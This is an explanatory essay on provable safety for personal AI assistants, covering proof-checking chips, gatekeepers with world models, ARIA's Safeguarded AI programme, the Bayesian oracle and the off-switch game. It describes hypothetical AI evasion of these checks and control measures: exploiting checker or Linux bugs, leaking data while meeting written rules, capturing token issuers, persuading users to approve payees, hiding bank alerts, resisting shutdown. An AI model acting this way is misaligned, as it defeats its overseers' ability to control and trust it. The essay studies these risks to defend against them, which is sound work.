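3. The phone works out for itself, from the code and the two rules, exactly which statement needs a proof. Otherwise the AI could attach a valid proof of something easier.
4. The proof checker goes through the proof and rejects it if any step is wrong.
5. If the proof passes, the chip runs the code. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the operating system remember which proofs it has checked, so that each program needs checking only once.

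If a criminal deletes the test on the account while the program is on its way to the phone, the phone derives a different statement in step 3. The old proof doesn't establish that statement, so the chip refuses the program. An app store's digital signature, by contrast, shows who approved a program, not what the program can do.

The trusted base includes the proof checker, the software that derives the statement, the chip, the list of approved accounts and the phone's clock, because a clock that jumps forward a month resets the limit. The rules also have to cover the phone as a whole. Two copies of the program, each with its own `spent`, could together pay out £2,000 without either breaking its limit, so the phone must let only one of them reach the bank.

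### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

The checker rejects flawed proofs, so any statement whose proof it accepts is true, even if a deceptive AI wrote the proof. Omohundro concludes in *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, an October 2023 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, that people can put even terrible models to good use.

*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* applies the same idea to a model's individual answers. It proposes training models to prove each answer to a verification program. A trained model succeeds only with high probability on typical inputs, but the verifier protects against wrong answers from any model on any input. When the model fails to find a proof, the user gets no answer, which is usually better than a false one.

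A hostile AI could get round the check in two ways. It could look for a bug in the checker, which is a good reason to keep the checker to a few hundred lines. More easily, it could write a program that obeys every rule and also does something the rules don't mention. The bill-paying program could send the user's list of payees to a stranger, and its proof would still be valid because neither rule concerns privacy.

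Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain responsible for the specification, with AGI helping to make sure it leaves nothing out. Relying on that help requires some of the trust that the checker was supposed to make unnecessary. An AI's suggestions for missing rules help if people understand and accept each one, but people have to trust the AI when it assures them that the list is complete.

### A limit the owner can't remove

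Tegmark and Omohundro's central argument is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This limit also applies to the AI's user. If a chip can't run a program that pays unapproved accounts, neither a criminal who takes over the assistant nor the owner can make it run one. In a separate talk, Tegmark describes the aim as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics. That description is too strong for most of these guarantees, because a proof about a chip's design applies to the physical chip only if the factory built it as designed.

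The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network so that anyone can run a copy. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, but it loses that control once other people have the weights. Training the model to refuse doesn't help much, because they can remove that training. Omohundro mentions someone who did this to one of Meta's open models in a day for $800. A limit built into the chip would still apply after the weights were released and the safety training was removed.

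Such a chip could protect people other than the owner, which none of the systems discussed so far does reliably. In the spyware example, CaMeL would allow the payment if the user had approved the seller, but the other person's phone could refuse to run any program without a proof that it doesn't pass on private data. This is also less intrusive than having the user's own phone examine what she buys.

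A chip of this kind could run today's assistants, even though nobody can prove much about a large neural network, because the network's weights can be data that a proved program reads. The bill-paying program obeys its two rules whatever account and amount a network gives it, so an open-weight model could run on the chip inside a program that limits what happens to the model's output. Training a new network would need a similar arrangement, since developers have to run the network before they know what it will do.

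This arrangement doesn't stop a person from using the model's text to do harm, for example by following a recipe for a toxin. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an owner might require the system never to invent bioweapons, but no one can yet write that requirement as a rule about text. Omohundro proposes limiting the AI's actions rather than its thoughts, by building checks into dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesisers. Those checks need a model of physical harm, which is much harder to write than a rule about payments.

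### Rice's theorem

A common objection is that Rice's theorem makes the scheme impossible. The theorem states that if some programs have a given property of what programs do and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

The proof for payments is short. Let P be any program that makes no payments, and build a new program from it:

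```
run P
send £1 to an unapproved account
```

The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. A method that could always recognise rule-breaking programs would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

The chip only has to check whether a program's proof is valid. If the proof is missing or wrong, the chip doesn't run the program, even if the program would have been harmless.

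Rice's theorem implies that the chip will refuse some harmless programs. Suppose every program that never breaks the payment rule had a proof that it never does. A computer could then test any program by running it while searching through all possible proofs in order of length. Eventually, either the program would make a forbidden payment or the search would find a proof that it never will. The computer could therefore always determine whether a program obeys the rule, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. So some harmless programs must have no proof, and the chip will refuse them.

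(Strictly, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. A phone with 8 gigabytes has a finite number of possible states, but the number is about 20 billion digits long, so checking them all is out of the question.)

Developers can often avoid the problem by adding a check to the program. If the second line of the program above sends the money only when the account is on the approved list, the program obeys the rule whether or not P finishes, and the proof takes one step. This works for any rule that software can enforce by stopping the program just before a forbidden action. It doesn't work for a rule that the program's output must reveal nothing about the user's secrets, because checking that rule requires comparing what the program would have done with different secrets.

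### The programs that a strict chip refuses

In practice, most of the programs the chip refused would be ones that have a proof nobody has found. Nearly all existing software is in this group, including the browsers, mail programs and PDF readers that an assistant depends on. In 2023, Omohundro described a friend's blockchain company that wanted proofs about its thousand lines of code. Proving everything would have taken years and cost too much, so specialists covered only the 20 most important lines.

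AI has made proofs much easier to produce since then, but they are not yet routine. A chip that required a proof of every specification would have rejected 16 of the 43 projects in the *Vero* benchmark even when the best AI agent wrote them, including any that lacked only one proof.

Security updates are particularly difficult. When someone discovers a flaw that the specification doesn't cover, the developer has to repair the program and prove that it still meets the specification. Until that proof is ready, the chip will keep running the flawed program, because it has a valid proof, and won't run the repaired one.

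Manufacturers would also face constant pressure to weaken the rules, because a phone that won't run popular apps sells badly. At the extreme, a manufacturer could adopt a specification that every program satisfies, which would protect nobody, and still advertise the phone as running only proved code. The burden of proving code would probably be heaviest for small developers and people who write programs for themselves. A user who wanted a ten-line script to sort her receipts would need an AI to prove it before her own phone would run it.

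For a personal AGI, it seems more sensible for the chip to require proofs only from programs that hold a password, send messages or move money, and to let everything else run in a sealed-off area. The PDF reader would then need no proof, as long as a verified kernel such as seL4 kept it from reaching the user's bank account.

### Governable AI

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, also use an external check but don't require proofs from the AI. They put a rule-enforcement module between the AI and the equipment it controls. The AI runs on a separate machine and can act only by sending commands to the module, which passes, changes or blocks each one. For example, if a car's AI commands too sharp a turn, the module reduces the steering angle to the maximum allowed at the car's current speed.

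Experts or officials write the rules and sign them with a private key stored in a portable device, which they use on an offline computer. The module loads only rules with a valid signature. When the machine starts, a security chip checks the signatures on the module and the operating system.

Wang and colleagues claim that this withstands an AI with "infinite intelligence" that wants to cause a catastrophe and knows every weakness in the system. Their theorem states that the module outputs an acceptable command for every command the AI could send and every state of the equipment. But they assume that people can write rules under which every corrected command is acceptable. The proof then shows that, if the signature checks work, the machine has the module and rules that people signed. It doesn't show that any actual set of rules is safe, and Wang and colleagues say the completeness of the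 rules is outside their scope.

Relying on a signature check also looks weak against such a powerful adversary. The check shows that the operating system was genuine when it started, but the prototype uses Linux, and a genuine copy of Linux can contain bugs that an attacker exploits while it is running. Wang and colleagues treat this kind of attack as blocked, but an AI that knows every weakness would know those bugs. A proof about the kernel itself would protect against this better than a signature.

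The other doubtful assumption concerns cryptography. They calculate that trying every 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even if everyone on Earth contributed a powerful computer. But some of the signature methods they recommend depend on the difficulty of problems such as factoring large numbers, which an attacker can do without trying every key. Omohundro points out that quantum computers could quickly break today's public-key cryptography, and says he is trying to design his own scheme without public-key methods.

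In one of several modest experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, planned routes on maps with blocked squares. Alone, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on a 3 × 3 map and 10% on a 7 × 7 map. It succeeded every time with the module, which rejected each illegal move and let the model try again. This shows that a simple checker can improve a weak planner. In other tests, the system refused to load altered rules and blocked a program that tried to control the equipment directly. None of the tests involved an attacker who exploited the operating system.

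The design could still suit a personal AGI. The assistant could run in a data centre while the user's phone held her bank password and enforced her rules, which would meet the requirement for separate machines. But the module would have to refuse bad payments instead of correcting them. If the builder's invoice was for £4,200 by mistake, reducing the payment to the £1,000 limit would not help.

### Proof-carrying output

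*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies proof-carrying code to an AI's answers. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can always evaluate. An AI's answer y to signed inputs x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI returns a proof along with y, and the person or company using the answer must check the proof with independent software before acting on the answer.

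Suppose φ is the rule for sales tax and the builder charges £350 before tax at 20%. The proof would show that 350 + 0.2 × 350 = 420, so the total on his invoice is right. It wouldn't show that he had finished the job or that the £350 was the agreed price. Avni and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover whether the inputs are true, whether the rule is correct, or free-form text, which includes most of what an assistant writes in an email.

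Avni and colleagues' main contribution to security is a record of each decision. Before acting, the user commits the question, rule, answer, proof, checker version and time to a ledger that nobody can edit later. The contents stay hidden until an auditor asks to see them. Avni and colleagues argue that this stops a company from later denying what its AI decided or which rule it applied. They have built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendation systems.

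This would help a user who wants to dispute a decision by her bank's AI, because the bank couldn't invent a justification afterwards. It is less useful as protection against her own assistant's mistakes, because a ledger doesn't physically stop anyone who acts without checking. A chip of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro want would block the action beforehand. The ledger also leaves the choice of rules to an authority, as *Governable AI* does.

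### Old chips and opened chips

Billions of existing chips run whatever program they are given, and people can keep using them. To address the problem of GPUs in people's basements, Omohundro suggests that future chips could require a steady supply of digital tokens, an idea he credits to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A regulator would issue tokens to approved projects, and a chip without fresh tokens would stop.

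This might slow the training of new frontier models, which needs large numbers of the newest chips. It would do little about models that people have already downloaded. Omohundro acknowledges in the same interview that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and his Mac can run language models at about 20 tokens (pieces of text) a second.

The severity of the problem depends on whom the guarantee should protect. A proof-checking chip protects a phone's owner from bad software on that phone, even if nobody else buys one. But it can't protect her from a criminal who runs an unrestricted model on an old laptop. That would require either nearly all powerful chips to comply or the systems he might attack to be secure themselves.

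Physical tampering is a bigger threat to this proposal than to *Governable AI*, which assumes that nobody attacks the hardware. A phone's owner has physical access to it for years, and she may be the person the chip is supposed to restrain. Omohundro accepts that someone with enough equipment can break into any device, such as by dissolving the top of a chip with acid and reading its secrets with an electron microscope. His remedy is zeroisation, a technique from the 1960s in which sensors detect an attack and the device erases its keys. The chip would also need shielding against stray signals, and its own small battery so that attackers can't learn the keys from its power use or stop the erasure by cutting the power.

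Erasing the keys protects the secrets, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to make the device useless, as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. A user could lose years of her assistant's memory to a thief, or to a cold night that sets off the temperature sensor, unless she had a backup. The backup would need equally good protection.

Erasure also can't help if the chip was faulty from the start. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a demonstration in which a tiny hidden component stores a little charge each time a rare instruction runs, and eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design doesn't rule out such an addition. They want proofs to cover manufacturing and sensors as well, and Omohundro hopes for a proof based on physics that no attack can extract a key. When the interviewer asked for a working example of a provably safe system, even in a limited domain, he said there wasn't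 one yet.

### Who holds the keys

Proof makes it unnecessary to trust the programmer, but somebody still chooses the specification. Fixing it permanently in the chip prevents anyone from abusing the power to change it, but also from correcting a mistake. If the specification can change, the chip needs a way to check that a change is authorised, and whoever holds the keys for authorising changes controls what every owner can run.

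The tokens give their issuer even more power. As a safety measure, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that tokens could expire quickly, so that an issuer could shut down every AI that depends on them by stopping the supply. This would be valuable against an AI that has escaped control, but it would also let a government or company switch off assistants that run on people's own devices. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users still had the option of running an open-weight model on their own computers. Under a token system, they might lose that option. Ball's argument that people need bargaining power against their rulers applies especially strongly here.

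The interviewer raised a related concern, that an AI would have a reason to deceive or capture whoever issues the tokens. Omohundro agreed entirely, saying that any limit on an AI creates an incentive to break that limit, so the mechanism has to be extremely secure.

Dividing the keys among several people protects against a stolen key or a corrupt official. *Governable AI* allows for rules that require signatures from any M of N authorised people. An attacker then needs M keys to impose a rule, while N − M + 1 people can block one by refusing to sign. With five of seven, an attacker needs five keys and three people can block a rule. If one government appoints all seven, however, the arrangement does little to check that government.

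Omohundro takes the danger of totalitarian control seriously and calls the technology morally neutral, because it would enforce a dictatorship's rules as reliably as a democracy's. He proposes higher-level rules about who may change the lower ones, with something like a bill of rights at the top. People would choose the highest rules by voting, and a change would take effect only with a proof that it was consistent with every rule above it. He describes these as initial thoughts and says many details remain to be worked out.

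Such a hierarchy could enforce rights that are easy to define, such as the owner's right to switch off her assistant or copy her data to another device. A right to free expression would be hard to enforce this way because courts interpret it case by case. The hierarchy also could not help people whose government left these rights out of the top-level rules. A standard could reduce this danger by keeping the compulsory rules few and public, and letting each owner add stricter ones for her own assistant.

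Votes on the rules may not be fully independent of the chips that enforce them. In the same interview, Omohundro imagines that everyone will have a personal AI that knows their deepest values, shields them from manipulative advertising and reports their detailed preferences in public votes. If those AIs ran on such chips, whoever wrote the current rules could influence what the AIs reported in a vote on changing those rules.

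## Checking each action against a model of the world

A chip that runs only proved code can enforce a spending limit, but many of the harms a user cares about happen outside the computer. A payment within the limit could still leave her short of rent, depending on what else leaves her account that week. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of methods intended to cover such effects. Dalrymple and colleagues define it as combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In a gatekeeper, the verifier checks each action before it takes effect, which is much easier than proving that the neural network proposing the actions is safe for every possible input.

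### Grades of model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their scales have 25 levels in total, of which these show the range:

| Component | Near the bottom | In between | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
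| Specification (0–7) | 2: plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the chance of failure |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves, though a small proof checker makes this less important.

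The levels rank safety, not feasibility, and a single system can mix them. For example, the proof about the three-line payment program holds for any input, so it needs no world model and belongs at Level 5. A claim about the real bank account does need a world model. A Level 9 proof based on a Level 1 simulator is only as reliable as the simulator.

### One payment through a gatekeeper

Suppose the user's joint account holds £1,500 on the 28th of the month, and her rent of £850 goes out on the 1st. Her specification requires that the rent payment have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The world model includes two other ways money could leave the account before the rent is paid. The other account holder may withdraw any amount up to £200, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that a £60 subscription renews.

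1. The assistant proposes paying the builder's £420 invoice today.
2. The world model calculates that £230 would be left after the rent, before any withdrawal or renewal.
3. The verifier looks for the worst withdrawal. If the other holder takes out more than £170, a renewal would make the rent fail. The chance of failure is then 1 in 50, which is over the limit.
4. The gatekeeper blocks the payment and tells the assistant why.
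5. The assistant proposes paying the builder on the 2nd, if the account still holds enough. The rent now leaves first, and at least 1,500 − 850 − 200 − 60 = £390 remains after it in every case. The gatekeeper accepts this plan.

The model assigns a probability to the subscription renewal but none to the other account holder's withdrawals, so the plan must work for every withdrawal she could make. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling people, because human behaviour is too complex to predict both accurately and in a way that others can check.

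This caution makes the builder wait, even though paying him today would have caused no trouble at least 49 times in 50.

Sometimes the verifier can't find a proof for any useful plan, so the system needs a backup. Switching off isn't always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which can't safely shut down its controller in traffic. ARIA's original thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme proposes a backup policy that performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. For most bills, the obvious backup is to wait and ask the user. But if a car insurance premium is due at midnight and the user is asleep, waiting could leave her uninsured, so the backup needs its own specification.

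### When several models fit the evidence

The rent example assumes that one model is right, but several theories will often fit what an assistant has seen. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on the chance of harm without needing to know which theory is true.

Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule updates this to a posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. One of the theories is assumed to be right, but it is not known which. If the theories were put to a vote, the right one could be outvoted when it predicts harm. Always following the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. The method therefore follows the most pessimistic theory among those that remain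 plausible.

For example, suppose the builder's invoice arrives with a new account number, and the assistant has three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that paying causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| The builder has changed banks | 90% | 0.1% |
| A criminal can alter some of his emails | 8% | 30% |
| A criminal sends all his emails | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average of the last column is about 4.3%. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the theory about altered emails counts, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, but the theory that a criminal sends all the emails doesn't, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The estimated chance of harm is then 30%. With α = 0.01, all three theories count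 and the estimate rises to 90%.

Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the acceptable chance of error. The theorem requires α to be less than δp. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate for any action.

To prove this, let q be the posterior of the true theory. When the data come from that theory, 1/q doesn't rise on average from one observation to the next. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, q always stays at or above δp, which is more than α. Since all the posteriors add up to 1, any theory with a posterior above α counts as plausible. The estimate is the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory, so it can't be lower than the true chance.

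The theorem allows the data to depend on what the assistant has already done, which suits an assistant that learns as it works. It assumes that the true theory is on the list and that a computer can calculate the posteriors. Neither assumption is realistic for a household. The theorem also depends on p, which nobody knows. If p is 0.1, α must be below 0.005 for a 95% guarantee, and the estimate for the invoice is 90%. If p is one in a million, α must be below 5 in 100 million, and very far-fetched theories can block a payment.

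Bengio and colleagues also prove a version without α or p, for data drawn independently from a source that never changes. With enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm gives a safe estimate. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and its assumption of an unchanging source fails when criminals change their methods.

They tested these rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about which features of an action bring rewards. The game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold, to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed about as well as averaging the theories.

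Each theory in the game had a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 1 in 20,000. At that level, the agent could probably do very little. The settings that worked well had no useful guarantee, even though the game met the theorem's assumptions far better than a real household would.

The experiment also shows how small risks add up. One comparison guardrail used the true theory and blocked any action with more than a 10% chance of an explosion, but many of its games still ended with one. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. A specification for a personal AGI therefore needs to limit the total risk over a whole year as well as the risk of each action.

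### The arithmetic of a wrong model

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is wrong. A wrong model could miss any kind of harm, so the proof supports only this limit:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The total risk is about 1 in 100, or 10,000 times the advertised figure. A better proof that reduced the proved risk to one in a billion would lower the total by only about 0.01 per cent, whereas making the model ten times less likely to be wrong would lower it almost tenfold.

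The true risk may be much smaller, since a model can be wrong without causing harm. If a wrong model leads to harm once in 1,000 times, the total risk is about 11 in a million. But the proof can't establish how often a wrong model leads to harm, so somebody has to estimate that rate from experience.

The chance that the model is wrong also has to be estimated from experience. By the same statistics as for the test invoices, showing that it is wrong less than once in a million times would take about three million correct predictions in a row. Testing the model's predictions therefore has the same limits as testing the AI's behaviour.

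Making a model's predictions less specific can make it more reliable. A prediction that a balance will be between £0 and £500 will be wrong less often than a prediction that it will be exactly £230. Dalrymple and colleagues also want software to compare the model's predictions with events while the system runs, and to switch to the backup when the two don't match. This limits the damage from a bad model, unless the first wrong prediction causes the harm.

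### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt described here to apply this framework. According to its original thesis, from February 2024, the programme aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds. ARIA hoped success would help persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In its simplified game-theoretic model, cooperation became rational if this route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

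ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to train AI for world modelling and verification. It cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no applicant.

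ARIA later dropped the next round of funding for physical applications too. Part of the original plan was to show that access through a gatekeeper was much less risky than general access to a chatbot. ARIA said AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI, which has both civilian and harmful uses, might not become openly available. If anyone can get an unrestricted model, a gatekeeper on one company's model doesn't prevent misuse of the others.

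Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. ARIA moved the £18m meant for machine learning into its tools for writing, storing and checking mathematical models and proofs. It also judged that international consensus on gatekeepers was now less likely to come in time, and decided to focus on making society more resilient.

Cybersecurity comes first, partly because HACMS had shown that verified software could withstand skilled attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections used by power grids and water systems. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. The programme has £59m and is due to end in late 2027.

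The results on ARIA's programme page are still preparatory. Its featured project, SAILS, concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners, but the page includes no report of a gatekeeper in everyday use.

For personal AGI, the cancelled work on physical applications is a bigger loss than international consensus. That work would have tested whether anyone can build a good enough model of the physical world. International consensus matters less because a gatekeeper, like a proof-checking chip, can protect its owner's bank account whatever systems other people run. The new plan does include a way to help people put goals and unspoken assumptions into formal terms, which a personal gatekeeper would need.

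### Dickson's objection and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that no model of the world will support strong guarantees about the physical world. Formal verification deduces results from complete rules about symbols. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have no such complete rules, and that even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that prominent supporters of formal methods have mostly dismissed them.

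Dalrymple and colleagues had already disputed part of this. They think today's best physical theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that a system can be built on them if it stays inside those domains. But the two sides are closer on starting conditions than they appear, because Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. That depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured.

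They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a gatekeeper needs a model that covers every dangerous plan. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own model. They argue more convincingly that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

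*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) concedes that no model represents the world perfectly, but argues that a perfect model isn't necessary. Ammann wants a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true and the system is safe at every temperature below 50, nobody needs to know the exact value. She argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but doesn't claim that it will succeed or remove all the risks of AI.

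This answers the objection that models are inexact, but it doesn't show that anyone can find an overapproximation that is sound and narrow enough to be useful. A model in which the temperature could be anything would be sound, but a gatekeeper that used it would never approve turning on the heating.

The dispute is clearest with machines that make DNA. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds ridicules the idea of proving biological safety. He says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, when scientists don't yet know what much human RNA does. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's essay, replied that he and Tegmark never proposed to predict which sequences are harmful. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make only those.

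This solution works well because it avoids the modelling problem. People judge what is safe, and the proof covers only whether the machine keeps to their list. But the machine can't make a useful new sequence until the board has approved it. A list of approved payees applies the same idea to a bank account.

Another commenter, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, called the agenda "vaporware" and said that monitoring for anomalies would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The point about monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks the model. Someone else pointed out that the paper was less than a year old, so the charge of vaporware seemed premature then. The charge is stronger now that ARIA has abandoned its next round of physical applications, though ARIA cited rapid AI progress,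 not a failed trial, as its reason.

### A world that contains people's minds

A third commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. This is the central difficulty for a personal AGI, since much of what it does is talk to people.

Treating people as unpredictable worked for the joint account because a person can withdraw only what the bank allows, but no similar limit applies to how someone might react to a message. Suppose the assistant drafts a note telling the builder that his work was late. He might apologise, walk off the job or become seriously distressed. If the model allows every possible reaction, almost any message could lead to a harmful one, so the gatekeeper blocks almost every message. If the model rules out the extreme reactions, it relies on an assumption about his psychology that could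 be false. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an AGI.

Their example of a household robot shows how easily a world model can leave people out. The specification requires that no harm comes to anyone in the home. The world model covers the layout of homes, household tasks and the robot's constraints, but the example doesn't mention a model of the people who live there.

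Harm is also difficult to define. In its 2024 thesis, ARIA suggests limiting the chance that an AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This works for a machine that should mostly stay out of people's way. But if a user relies on her assistant to renew her insurance and it doesn't, the result is the same as if it had done nothing, so the failure doesn't count as harm. Comparing the assistant with a competent human helper would catch the omission, but someone would then have to define what a competent helper does.

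One could use a measurable substitute, such as whether the user complains. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that substitutes tend to fail once an AI optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, the assistant could reduce complaints by hiding the bank's alerts instead of making fewer mistakes.

Learning what harm is from data doesn't remove this problem. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. Both theories fit accurate records equally well, however many there are. The researchers' rule offers some protection, because with a small enough α both theories probably stay on the plausible list until the records first fail. If tampering with the records is harm under the right theory, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt. This requires somebody to have included such a theory from the start.

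A personal assistant is therefore among the hardest settings for this method. Every household is different, so experts can't audit one world model for everyone, as they can with a kernel. The people in the model also change in response to the assistant's advice. Stabilising the climate, which Dalrymple and colleagues also list as a possible use, may be harder still, because a mistake could harm billions of people and would be difficult to reverse. Most of an assistant's mistakes are small, and many can be undone.

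ARIA's original criteria for a good first application lead to much the same conclusion. ARIA wanted problems that scientists already understand in principle, that don't depend heavily on tiny differences in starting conditions, and that have an existing controller to compare against. Some of an assistant's jobs meet all three criteria, although conversation with a friend meets none of them.

### Payments and home devices

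Suppose, for example, that an AI controls a home's heating, and the specification is that the house never falls below 5°C, so that the pipes don't freeze. In the world model, the house cools by at most 0.3°C in ten minutes when the heating is off and doesn't cool when it is on. A simple thermostat reads the temperature every ten minutes and, if it is below 7°C, keeps the heating on until the next reading. Otherwise, the AI is free to turn the heating on or off.

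If one reading is at least 7°C, the next is at least 6.7°C. If a reading is between 6.7°C and 7°C, the thermostat keeps the heating on and the house doesn't get colder. A house that starts at 7°C or above therefore never falls below 6.7°C, whatever the AI does. The thermostat is the backup, and it works without a model of the AI or the people in the house.

People can still violate the model's assumptions. If the user leaves a window open during a hard frost, the house may cool even with the heating on. A monitor can detect this and warn her, which helps if she is near enough to close the window. The proof also doesn't guarantee her comfort or a reasonable gas bill. Both depend on what she wants, which is harder to specify than the temperature at which pipes freeze.

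Payments suit this kind of check for similar reasons. Balances are numbers, banks enforce limits on withdrawals, and most regular bills have known dates. Besides enforcing a monthly limit and a list of approved accounts, a gatekeeper can check that enough money remains for the rent. It can't tell whether a builder finished a job unless someone who has seen the work confirms it. A gatekeeper can also enforce a rule that a door lock opens only for listed keys, but not a rule that it opens only for people with good intentions.

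A gatekeeper for these narrow jobs could run alongside an assistant whose safety hasn't been proved and that handles everything else. The assistant could still influence what the gatekeeper allows by talking to the user. If the gatekeeper blocks a payment to an unapproved account, the assistant may be able to persuade her to approve the account, and the payment will then go through. A waiting period for new payees, or confirmation from a second person, would make this harder. Proving that the assistant won't mislead her would again require a model of her mind.

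## Guarantees that an assistant serves its user

A gatekeeper enforces written requirements, but most users never write down what they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes machines that don't need a complete list of a person's preferences. Such a machine aims only to satisfy those preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about them. Russell calls these machines "provably beneficial". The proofs so far concern a mathematical model known as the assistance game.

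### The assistance game

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff at every step. The person knows her goal, which is represented by a set of parameters θ. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ and learns more by watching what she does. The payoff depends on the situation, both players' actions and θ. A solution is a pair of strategies with the highest expected total payoff.

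For the builder's invoice, θ might include the fact that the user will pay only for finished work. The machine can't look this up, but it gets some evidence of it if she cancels a payment or complains about the job.

Most chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this can reward answers that fool the rater. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on θ, which represents what the person wants, instead of on the person's approval, so the machine gains nothing by making bad work look good. But nobody can read θ from a real person, so whoever trains the machine has to use a substitute.

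### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine that is uncertain about its goal would leave the switch alone. The machine is considering one action. It can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

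Suppose the action is paying the builder's bill. There is a 0.9 probability that the user wants it paid, in which case paying is worth +40 to her, and a 0.1 probability that she is disputing it, in which case paying is worth −60.

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30.
- Waiting for a user who always judges correctly is worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always judges correctly. If the action has value U, waiting yields the larger of U and 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

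Real users make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly at rate e, whether or not the bill is in dispute, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 40 − 0.1 × e × 60 = 36 − 42e.

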